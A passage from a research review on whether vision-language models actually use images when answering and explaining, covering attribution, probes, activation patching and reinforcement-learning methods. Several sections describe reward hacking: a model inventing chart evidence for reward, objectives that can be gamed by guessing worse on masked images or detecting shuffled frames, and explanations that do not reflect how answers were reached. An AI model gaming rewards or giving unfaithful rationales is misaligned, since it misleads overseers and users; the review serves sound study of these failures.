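|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% | 0.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% | 0.43 |

All four models relied more on the image when explaining than when answering. A model that answers from a text prior and then uses the image to justify its answer would show this gap. But the gap doesn't prove that this happened, because a sentence that describes an image has to draw on it, whatever produced the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank report a larger gap when the models reasoned before answering. That holds for their caption-matching tasks, but on VQA the text shares hardly changed, and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral's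 explanations relied slightly more on text.

They also conclude that the models are heavily text-centred, but a small image share can be compatible with an answer that depends entirely on the image. The text includes the question, and without it even a model with perfect vision wouldn't know what to answer. In one task, a model had to choose between a photo's caption and a caption that didn't fit. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral chose correctly on all 100 samples with a text share of 96%, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without using the photo.

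The Shapley values are also rough estimates. Parcalabescu and Frank usually divided each image into 36 patches to roughly match the length of the text. With 72 inputs, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible combinations, and their method samples 145 of them. Even so, one example took about 7 minutes on a graphics processor, or 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models.

CC-SHAP has one clear advantage over tests that edit the reasoning and check for a changed answer. On VQA, several of those tests rated the same models 0% or 100% faithful, depending on the test, because almost any change in the wording of a free-form answer counted as a different answer. After one edit, a model's answer about where a horse was changed from "on the sidewalk" to "city intersection", and it is unclear whether the two answers differ in meaning. CC-SHAP avoids this problem because it doesn't require deciding whether two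 answers are different. However, it only hides inputs and measures the output probabilities, so it doesn't show what happens inside the model between them.

### Probes for answers that ignore the image

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing an input. If the probe can predict a property of the answer, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use that information.

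*Mirage Probes* tested whether activations reveal that a model has ignored an image it was given. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and nobody can observe directly whether a model ignored an image. The researchers therefore ran each question with and without the image and labelled the response to the image as follows:

- It was mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer and the word overlap between the two responses (the cosine similarity of their word counts) was above 0.7.
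- It was non-mirage-like if the model, when run without the image, said that it couldn't answer or was unsure because the image was missing.
- The remaining responses were ambiguous, and the researchers left them out.

A probe could do well on such data just by recognising topics, since some topics produce more mirages than others. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. If the five versions produced both mirage-like and non-mirage-like responses, the researchers kept one of each as a pair. Both responses in a pair are therefore about the same image and nearly the same question.

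The two main models were Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. A plain linear probe used activations from the run with the image and predicted the label from a weighted sum of them. A difference probe used the activations with the image minus those without it. As a control, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the words of the responses. The probe results below are for the residual stream, the running state that each layer adds to. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

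| Model | Benchmark | Words only | Plain probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| | MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| | MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The difference probe's 97.4% is less impressive than it looks because its task was much easier. Its input comes from the same two runs that determine the label. A mirage-like label requires the two responses to be nearly identical, while a non-mirage-like label usually means one response describes an image and the other says there isn't one. The activations cover the text of the responses, so the difference between the two runs' activations should be small in the first case and large in the second. The probe can get most labels right by detecting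 whether the responses differ, which anyone could do by reading them.

The plain probe is the fairer test because it has no access to the run without the image. It scores 75% on VQA-RAD, 13 points better than a control that uses only the words of the response. On MedXpertQA, its advantage for Ovis2.5-2B is only about one point, and that probe had just 18 training and validation examples. The control also leaves out the question, and adding a phrase such as "in this image" to the question could make a model more likely to point out that the image is missing. Because the activations carry information about the question too, the probe may be detecting the question's wording instead of whether the model used the image.

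The abstract states that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from textual biases without using any visual content. In the other, it forms a "spurious image" internally and answers as if it were looking at it. The body of the paper presents this as a hypothesis, based mainly on the probes' better results on VQA-RAD. The researchers also measured how the question changed the model's probability of the correct answer, compared with the prompt "What is the answer?" On VQA-RAD the question lowered that probability on average, so they infer that the text gave little help and the model must have imagined a picture. But a text prior can also favour a wrong answer, which would lower the probability of the correct one without any imagined picture. Training separate probes on questions that seemed to need an image and questions that didn't failed to improve accuracy, which is mild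 evidence against the hypothesis.

Ahmed and colleagues call their main result correlational and note that they didn't test any intervention, such as changing the activations that the probe relies on and checking whether the model starts to use the image.

### Tracing an answer by asking questions

Fang and colleagues divide the task of completing a caption into four stages. For the photo of women playing soccer while men play volleyball, the stages are:

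1. Recognising the evidence: "Is soccer being played in the image?"
2. Linking it to the right people: "Are the women playing soccer?"
3. Rejecting the misleading alternative: "Are the women playing volleyball?"
4. Filling in the blank in the original caption.

Models did better at all three questioning stages when the image had corrected a wrong guess from the text than when it had not. The average difference was 10 points at the first stage, 11 at the second and 34 at the third, so the two groups seem to differ most in rejecting the alternative.

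Fang and colleagues don't measure anything inside the model, although they describe their work as a mechanistic analysis. The first three stages are yes-or-no questions, and the fourth is the model's ordinary answer. They say the stages aren't meant to describe the model's internal steps. Each question also starts a new run. Asking about soccer may lead a model to look for soccer, which it might not have done while completing the caption.

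Their results also suggest that models rarely override evidence they have handled correctly at every earlier stage. On captions where models passed the first three stages, they completed 90% to 96% acceptably when the text prior favoured a wrong word over the reference answer by at least 99 to 1, and 93% to 98% when the prior was weaker.

The researchers tested whether the prior could cause the remaining errors by rewording captions to weaken it. They collected 100 pairs of original and reworded captions for each of five models. One caption describes a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to her __". Changing this to "holding in front of her __" reduced the relative preference for "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148 and changed the model's answer from "nose" to "face". The intervention changes the text, however, and the new phrase also fits "face" better. The researchers chose the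 pairs to show that such changes can happen, so the pairs don't indicate how often they do.

### Following the colour through the layers

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten models on 493 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana. At each layer, they converted the model's internal state into scores for possible next words, as if the model had to answer at that point. They then compared the score for the visible colour ("blue") with the score for the object's usual colour ("yellow"). On average, the visible colour began to score higher 36% to 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. At the last layer, it scored higher on 58% to 96% of the pictures.

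The researchers measured how much a model's internal state differed between the blue banana and an ordinary one. For most models, the difference was about as large when the model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue". A linear probe could also read the visible colour from early layers almost equally well in both cases. This is fairly strong evidence that many of these models had information about the colour and still gave the wrong answer, and it avoids the problem of asking a separate question.

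The researchers then used activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. When they copied the states of all tokens from the run with an ordinary banana into the run with a blue one, between 60% and 84% of answers changed from the visible colour to the usual one. Copying only the last token's state changed between 0% and 1% of answers. The image tokens accounted for most or all of the effect in every model, and the text tokens for almost none.

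The patching shows that the image tokens influence the answer, but it doesn't show that a prior overrides them. An ordinary banana is yellow, so a model that switches to "yellow" after the copying may be following the new picture. The evidence that the prior overrides the image in the failures is still mainly correlational. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to fix the failures by adjusting activations in early layers, which improved reliance on the image by at most 3.8% and made some models worse.

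*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* tested the reverse problem with the same kind of pictures. For example, the researchers showed five models a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. The models gave the usual colour only 18% to 56% of the time, because they tended to report the colour in the picture. The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that produce the usual colour, focusing on attention heads, the components in each layer that pass information between tokens.

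Disabling 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads switched 68% to 96% of correct answers about the usual colour to the visible colour, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of correct answers about the visible colour. For these models and questions, reporting what the picture shows seems to be the default, and answering from memory depends on a small set of heads. This is evidence against the idea that language always dominates, though it may not extend to counting, where models performed very badly on altered images.

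### Attention to the image during long answers

Attention weights are easy to record, so researchers often use the total weight on image tokens to measure how much a model looks at the image. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) found that this weight had dropped considerably after about 20% of the response. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that it became negligible as reasoning continued. Showing the image again, or inserting a phrase such as "I have to look back", raised it sharply.

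Some of the decline in attention to the image would occur even if a head's behaviour didn't change, because attention weights sum to 1 and each new token takes a share. If a prompt has 500 image tokens and 100 text tokens, a head that attends equally to every token gives the image 83% of its attention at the start and 31% after 1,000 new tokens.

More attention to an image doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses it more. Shi and colleagues found that models often failed to notice a swapped image even after a prompt to look again. PaliGemma, one of the models in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, switches between an object's visible colour and its usual colour without shifting attention between image and text. Instead, the content of the tokens it attends to changes. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that certain attention heads matter when the image conflicts with the model's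 knowledge. Blocking those heads' attention to the image had no effect on ordinary questions about which objects a photo contains, although removing the whole image reduced accuracy on those questions to chance. For the same reason, the attention maps that Lv and colleagues used to sort errors on SPD-Faith Bench may not show how much a model used the image.

In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) found that attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens in eight models. To check this pattern, they deleted all the image tokens from the model's memory partway through its answer. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-32B.

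| Benchmark | Image kept | Deleted after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (maths) | 74.3% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| LogicVista (visual logic) | 51.6% | 27.9% | 35.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |
| MMStar (mixed) | 62.3% | 56.9% | 60.8% | 61.1% | 61.8% |
| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading images) | 75.7% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.6% | 75.6% |

The early tokens clearly matter most, but the results for late deletion are partly an artefact of answer length. If an answer has only 150 tokens, deleting the image after 200 does nothing. This probably explains much of the flat line on HallusionBench, where few answers seem to have been longer than 200 tokens. On LogicVista, where more answers were that long, deleting the image after 200 tokens still lowered the model's score by 5.6 points.

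An answer can also depend on the image long after the model has stopped attending to it. If the model first writes that the banana is green and then reasons from that sentence, the image has determined the answer through the text. Reading the image once may be efficient, but the model then relies on what it wrote, and Lyu and colleagues showed how often models follow a false sentence in that text.

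### What researchers have checked by intervention

The methods differ in what they change to test their claims.

| Work | What the researchers changed | What they observed |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP and CC-SHAP | Which inputs the model receives | Output probabilities |
| *Mirage Probes* | Nothing inside the model | Whether activations predict a label |
| Fang and colleagues | The wording of captions | The completed word |
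| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Internal states, copied between runs | The colour named |
| *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* | Attention heads, disabled | The colour named |
| Sammani and Deligiannis | Image tokens, deleted during the answer | Accuracy |

The three studies that intervened inside the model broadly agree on where it uses the image. Sammani and Deligiannis also removed image tokens from the later layers only. On WeMath, Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, kept its accuracy when the removal began five layers before the end (73.1%, against 72.3% normally), but fell to 52.1% when it began fifteen layers before the end. By the last few layers, the model has evidently moved the visual information it needs into the text tokens. This is consistent with Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' finding that the visible colour usually overtakes the remembered one in the middle-to-late layers. It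 also fits the location of the heads for remembered colours, which are mostly in the second half of the network.

The high text shares from MM-SHAP are compatible with the large effect of patching image tokens because the two methods measure different things. MM-SHAP counts the question as part of the text's contribution, while patching keeps the question fixed and changes only the visual information. Patching is closer to the right test for an overseer who wants to know whether an answer depended on the picture.

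A tester can also apply patching to a single answer if they have the model's weights and a suitable second picture, but neither is usually available while a system is in use. A probe would be more practical because it needs only the activations from the original run. However, *Mirage Probes* trained its probes on labels that are guesses about whether the model used the image. Patching results would make much better labels because they show whether the image changed the answer, but nobody seems to have trained probes on them yet.

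## Experiments on training models to explain

A model can learn to explain its answers by imitating example rationales or through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Either method could make the model rely more on the image, rely less on it, or only write about it more convincingly. Its benchmark score could rise in any of these cases, so the most informative experiments change what a model trains on or measure its perception separately from its reasoning.

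### Where example rationales come from

Much of the early training material came from text-only models. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write training samples for LLaVA from captions and object coordinates, and about half of these samples were pieces of reasoning. In one example, the captions describe people fitting luggage into an SUV. GPT-4 wrote a question about the challenges these people face and answered that the many suitcases and backpacks suggest a lot of belongings. The reasoning fits the photo, but GPT-4 took every fact in it from text. A model that imitates such examples receives the photo during training, so it can still learn what a suitcase looks like, but it gets no practice in noticing things that the captions and coordinates leave out. Imitation can also teach a model the style of a visual explanation without any images. The text-only chest X-ray model, for example, wrote convincing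 rationales.

Later datasets used stronger models that could see the image. *To See is to Believe* (2023) introduced LVIS-Instruct4V, a set of questions and answers that GPT-4V wrote with access to the images, on the grounds that data written from descriptions limits how well a model learns fine visual detail. This approach also risks passing on the stronger model's errors and teaching a weaker model to state details that its own vision can't make out.

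People who have seen the image can also write explanations or mark which parts of it matter. These explanations and annotations are probably the best grounded, but they record what people relied on, so a model can learn to cite the same evidence while reaching its answer in some other way.

### Right regions and random regions

An older experiment shows how easily researchers can misread the benefit of human guidance. Two methods, HINT and SCR, trained models to base their answers on image regions that people had found relevant. Both raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on the dataset that Agrawal, Batra and colleagues had re-sorted so that the common answers differed between training and test. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions.

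| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the regions and reached 48.9% accuracy with a penalty that pushed the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero.

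They concluded that the methods worked by weakening memorised answers, which helps on a test where those answers are usually wrong. Two other results fit this explanation. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. It also lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on the ordinary dataset, where common answers remain useful.

The human guidance had some effect, since models trained on the relevant regions were better at finding them than models trained on the wrong ones. But in 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the region that most influenced the answer was not among the three most relevant. These were small models that picked an answer from a fixed list, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. If a model improves after training on visual explanations, researchers should still use the same control by checking whether it improves as much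 after training on wrong ones.

### Imitation improves reasoning more than reading

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, measured perception and reasoning separately. They trained two 2-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, to solve Sudokus and graph-colouring puzzles shown as images. The models first transcribed the puzzle into text and then reasoned about it. Each training example combined a correct transcription with reasoning from Qwen3-32B, a text-only model. To test reasoning alone, they supplied the correct transcription and let the model continue.

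Both models started near zero on both skills. On Sudoku, imitation raised Qwen3-VL's reasoning accuracy by 43.6 points and its transcription accuracy by 9.8. For InternVL3.5, the gains were 44.8 and 0.2 points. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller transcription gains to the transcription's short length. It made up about 2% of the text in the training examples, and ordinary training weights every token equally. When they gave the transcription more weight, models transcribed the puzzles more accurately but improved less at reasoning, which supports this explanation.

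The scoring may exaggerate the gap, because a transcription counts as correct only if it contains no errors. If a model read each of a Sudoku's 81 cells correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get the whole grid right only 1.6% of the time. A model's reading could therefore improve a lot before its score rose noticeably. This strictness makes sense for a Sudoku, since one wrong digit usually ruins the solution, but small errors matter less for most questions about photos.

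### What answer-reward training credits

In answer-reward training, nobody supplies a rationale. The model makes several attempts at each question, and the training program rewards the attempts that end in the correct answer. The usual method is GRPO, which compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

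Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and Â<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's advantage. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at "What colour is the banana?" for a photo of a yellow banana, and a correct answer earns 1 point. A model that answers from its text prior will probably write "yellow" all eight times. Every reward then equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. (The software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The group therefore gives the model no training signal to use the photo.

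A photo of a green banana doesn't necessarily help. If all eight attempts say "yellow", every reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The model learns from the photo only if at least one attempt says "green". Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, give the probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers:

$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

where p is the chance that a single attempt is correct. If the model says "green" in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight is mixed only 7.7% of the time. So the photos that would best correct a strong prior are mostly wasted.

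Mixed groups have a different problem, which is that every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it describes the image accurately. Suppose the photo shows a plain yellow banana in greenish light, and the model answers "yellow" in six attempts and "green" in two. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If the model mentions nonexistent brown spots in a correct attempt, the words "brown spots" get the same +0.58 as the word "yellow", while an accurate description of the stem's shape in a wrong attempt gets −1.73.

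GRPO consistently reinforces an invented detail only if the detail appears in a larger share of the correct attempts than of the wrong ones. If the imaginary spots appear in three of the six correct attempts and one of the two wrong ones, the three credits of about 0.58 cancel out the single penalty of about 1.73. But training puts no systematic pressure on a detail to be true if it has no bearing on the answer. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise criticises this kind of reward for crediting every step equally, whether or not the step is correct.

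Wu and colleagues found that the reward in their puzzles correlated more strongly with correct reasoning (0.65 to 1.00) than with correct transcription (0.34 to 0.43), across 2,500 attempts in each setting. A perfect transcription receives no reward if the reasoning after it fails. As with imitation, reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than transcription in all four combinations of model and puzzle.

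### Reasoning models compared with the originals

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compared eight published reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. All eight did worse than the originals on five benchmarks that mainly test perception. On average, models that had learned to imitate written reasoning before reinforcement learning did worst, and models trained only with reinforcement learning fell between them and the originals.

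The researchers describe this as more hallucination, but much of what they measured is ordinary accuracy, so some of the errors may be misreadings rather than inventions. The ranking of the training methods is also uncertain. On their own benchmark, the four 7-billion-parameter models trained only with reinforcement learning answered 60.3% to 63.3% of perception questions correctly, compared with 55.7% and 59.2% for the two also trained to imitate reasoning. But among the 3-billion-parameter models, the one trained to imitate reasoning scored 50.6%, while the other two scored 48.7% and 52.8%. Different teams built these models with different data, and Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they retrained none of them and studied only one model family.

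They also varied how long the models reasoned, partly by adjusting the models' internal activity. Accuracy usually rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer, and it peaked earlier on perception questions than on maths. The decline fits the idea that models drift away from the image. The adjustment itself could also cause the decline, because it pushes a model further from its normal state the more it changes the length.

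In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on roughly 47,000 questions about spatial relations and counting, adding geometry problems in some runs. They tested the model at intervals and used another model to judge whether the conclusion of its written reasoning matched its final answer. As training went on, accuracy rose, but the share of responses whose reasoning was correct and matched the answer generally fell.

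Zhao, Shah and colleagues call this a loss of faithfulness, but they specify that they mean only agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Agreement is a weaker property than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because a text prior can produce both an answer and a rationale that agrees with it. A loss of agreement also does not show that a model uses the image less, since the model may read the answer correctly from the image and then generate reasons that do not match it. The result does show that a reader learns less about the answer from the reasons. The experiment needs repeating, because results varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random seed.

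The same researchers tested five published reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and suppressed their reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block. Across 25 combinations of model and benchmark, this lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points and raised it by as much as 6.2. ViGoRL-Spatial, which was trained to tie its reasoning steps to coordinates in the image, did better without reasoning on all five benchmarks. The written reasoning therefore added little on these spatial questions, but it could still do harm, since inserting a false first sentence lowered accuracy substantially. Liu, Xu and colleagues used a similar method but found that empty reasoning lowered their models' accuracy on both maths and perception. The two groups used different models and benchmarks, so whether reasoning helps probably depends on both.

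Closed models such as o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted themselves much less often in Zhao, Shah and colleagues' tests. The researchers take this as a sign that the problem comes from how developers train open models. That is plausible, but companies may show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, and a summary can leave out a contradiction.

An obvious response is to reward models for reasoning that agrees with their answers, as well as for accuracy. When Zhao, Shah and colleagues did this, the reasoning stayed consistent with the answers. But when the training data also included true and false captions, the models tended to learn the shortcut of following the helpful captions.

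### Where reasoning training helped

Other comparisons favour the reasoning models. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* tested ordinary and reasoning versions of the same models, including Qwen3-VL at three sizes. The researchers cut the reasoning off at different points and asked for an answer. On MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, the Qwen3-VL reasoning versions became steadily more accurate as the researchers kept more of the reasoning, while the ordinary versions' accuracy hardly changed. The later steps therefore contributed to the reasoning versions' answers.

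To measure how much reasoning corrected mistakes, the researchers took the share of wrong first answers it fixed and subtracted the share of right first answers it made wrong. This net gain was larger for reasoning versions. With Qwen3-VL, it was largest when the problem was written out in full and shrank as more of the information moved into the image, which suggests the model had mainly improved at working from text. However, InternVL3.5's reasoning versions did slightly better on the more visual problems.

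Reinforcement learning may also be why some models admitted biases more often in Balasubramanian and colleagues' planted-hint tests. The biases also affected those models' accuracy less. One proposed explanation is that rewarding correct answers encourages reasoning that actually leads to them. But these were finished products from different companies, with no versions from before reinforcement learning to compare them with, so their training data or size could also explain the difference.

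### Training without the images

Ye and colleagues tested more directly whether a model learns from images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on geometry problems and changed only what accompanied each question: the real diagram, a text description of it, a plain grey picture or nothing. The original model scored 17.5% with diagrams and 6.8% without. The table lists how many percentage points each kind of training added.

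| Supplied during training | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested without |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| Text description | 17.1 | 3.7 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| Grey picture | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Training without diagrams produced more than half of the improvement. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training on grey pictures instead produced 78% of the full gain. Most of the gain disappeared when the diagrams were removed at test time, so the models were using them. They had apparently learned something from text that they could apply to a diagram, such as how to work through a geometry problem. Better formatting doesn't explain the result, because training without diagrams still produced about half of the gain on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer.

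Most studies of reasoning training lack this control. Singla and colleagues, for example, reported large gains from GRPO when they tested with images, but some of those gains might have appeared even if the model had trained without images.

Ye and colleagues also tested which visual skills had changed. They paired pictures that differed in one fact, asked the same question about both, and gave credit only if a model answered both correctly, so a model that ignored the picture would score zero. Training on geometry with real diagrams raised scores for reading a value marked with an arrow by 14.3 points, and training on grey pictures raised them by 13.8. Scores for finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate barely changed with real diagrams (+1.8 points) and fell slightly with grey pictures (−2.8).

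Longer training on real diagrams made this skill worse. In two runs of 400 steps, the geometry score rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but the share of plot pairs answered correctly fell from the original model's 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. The geometry benchmark alone would not have revealed this loss. The loss may not occur in larger models, since ordinary training with real diagrams improved a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the same task by 3.5 points, but the researchers don't report a 400-step run at that size.

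*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) traces the gains from reinforcement learning mainly to the model's middle and later layers. The gains depended on training those layers, and copying the changes into another model transferred the gains. Li and colleagues conclude that this training improves how a model connects what it sees to its reasoning, but doesn't uniformly improve perception. The patching and image-deletion experiments also found that much of the use of visual information happens in these layers.

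### Questions that require looking

The same reward can teach a model to use the image if it can't earn the reward any other way. Ye and colleagues generated plots of labelled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In one plot, the lowest point is at (−1, −1). In a twin plot, that point is at (6, −1), so the same question has a different answer. Before training, the model almost never answered these questions correctly without the image.

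They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ordinary GRPO on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on plots with 20. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5% after 100 steps, but fell to zero when they replaced the test plots with grey pictures. Training on grey pictures produced essentially no gain. The image encoder stayed frozen, so the improvement came from how the language model used visual information it was already receiving.

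One variation tests the credit argument almost directly. The researchers kept the plots in the training data but added a caption from which the model could work out the answer. The model still answered 97% to 99% of the training questions correctly after 30 steps, so it earned about as much reward as it did without captions. But its accuracy on new plots without captions rose by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the model trained without captions. It learned much less from the plots because it could earn the reward by reading the captions.

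The plots are artificial, and Ye and colleagues leave natural photos to future work. After 30 steps of training only on plots, accuracy on a broad set of ordinary visual questions was 41.9%, compared with 50.9% for the untrained model. Training on a mixture with two-thirds ordinary questions avoided this drop. The researchers scored only the answers, so a model that has learned to find the right point could still give reasons that don't describe how it found it.

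## Experiments on training models to use the image or decline

Rewarding only correct answers leaves two faults uncorrected. A model may answer from its text prior even when the image is good, and it may answer as usual when the image is missing or irrelevant to the question. Developers have to train against each fault separately, because fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other.

### Training for a difference between full and masked images

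Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, sorted 200 wrong answers from a 3-billion-parameter model that they had trained with GRPO. They traced 67% of the errors to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, keeps the usual reward for correct answers and adds a term to the training objective. After the model has written a response, the software calculates how probable the same response would be with a large share of the image, typically 60%, masked at random:

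$$r=\frac{\pi(o\mid q,I)}{\pi(o\mid q,I_{\text{mask}})}$$

Here π is the model's probability for the response o, given the question q and either the full image I or the masked one. A ratio near 1 means that hiding most of the image made little difference. Training then increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$J=J_{\text{GRPO}}+\gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi(\cdot\mid q,I)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid q,I_{\text{mask}})\bigr]$$

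The weight γ is small, usually 0.01 or 0.02.

A model can increase this term without getting better at reading the photo. Suppose it answers "green" about a green banana with probability 0.6 given the full photo and 0.4 given the masked one, a ratio of 1.5. If it learns to read the photo better and the first probability rises to 0.9, the ratio becomes 2.25. But if the first probability stays at 0.6 and the second falls to 0.1, the ratio becomes 6, even though the model has only become worse at guessing from a masked photo. The answer reward doesn't discourage this, because it scores only responses to the full photo.

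Wang and colleagues also observed a more drastic failure. With γ at 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for plain GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at 0.02 and wrote unrelated words in the middle of its reasoning. Such words can make the two distributions differ without describing anything in the image. As the model collapsed, its predictions became less certain with both the full image and the masked one, so the researchers added a penalty for uncertainty in both cases. The penalty prevented the collapse at 0.02 but not at 0.04.

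### How much PAPO improved accuracy

Wang and colleagues added PAPO to GRPO and to DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL models over nine scores from eight benchmarks.

| Training method | Model size | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3 billion | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| GRPO | 7 billion | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| DAPO | 3 billion | 52.4% | 55.2% |
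| DAPO | 7 billion | 55.0% | 63.2% |

The last row exaggerates the benefit, because the DAPO run without PAPO collapsed late in training. In the second row, most of the gain comes from one benchmark, a counting test where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The other eight scores rose by only about 1.3 points on average. Counting requires the image, so this is some evidence of better perception. Wang and colleagues also found 30.5% fewer perception errors when they repeated their manual analysis. But the improvement seems much narrower than you would think from the averages.

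A comparison in *Seeing with You* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) fits this reading. On its eight benchmarks, which did not include the counting test, the two 7-billion-parameter PAPO models scored 44.7% and 46.2%, slightly below the 45.5% and 47.4% for the GRPO and DAPO baselines. Miao and colleagues were promoting a different method and trained those baselines themselves, so small differences don't mean much.

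Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, found PAPO ahead of GRPO and said they had reproduced all the baselines. However, their 3-billion-parameter results for both methods are within 0.1 points of the original figures on all six benchmarks the two papers share. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, so this probably shouldn't count as an independent replication.

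### Adding noise and shuffling video frames

A model trained with PAPO might learn to react to any disturbance of the image. Gao and colleagues therefore compare three versions of each image: the original, one with parts masked, and one with noise that leaves the content recognisable. Their method trains the model to change its output when masking removes evidence, but not when noise is added. With 7-billion-parameter models, the method averaged about 76% on four medical benchmarks, compared with 72.4% for PAPO and 70.4% for GRPO.

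*PRPO* (2026) applies a similar comparison to individual words, because a single measure of change can reinforce words that are merely sensitive to noise. Both methods still allow the loophole in the banana example, because a model can widen the gap by guessing worse from the masked photo, as long as it ignores the noise.

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos and subtracted a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer when the frames were shuffled.

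| Penalty λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

Xu thinks the penalty removed accuracy that had come from shortcuts. The reward formula suggests that it may instead have discouraged correct answers based on the video. Without the penalty, a correct answer in the right format earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.1. With λ at 1, a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0, less than a wrong answer. This makes sense only if the correct answer depends on the order of the frames. If the question is what colour a car is, a model that uses the video should give the same answer whether or not the frames are shuffled, and the penalty trains it not to. The model could also earn the full reward by detecting shuffled frames and switching to another answer.

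Xu also found that the penalty reduced the share of unchanged answers to 60% when it started before that share had begun to climb, but the share stayed between 78% and 88% when the penalty started late. This result comes from one model and has the same problem of interpretation.

### Rewarding a description of the image

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that earned a high reward for answering a chart question correctly, even though it made up the visual evidence. One remedy is to reward the evidence separately. *Visionary-R1* (2025) has the model describe the image first, and rewards the description if a text-only model can answer the question from it.

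Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, use the same model for both jobs:

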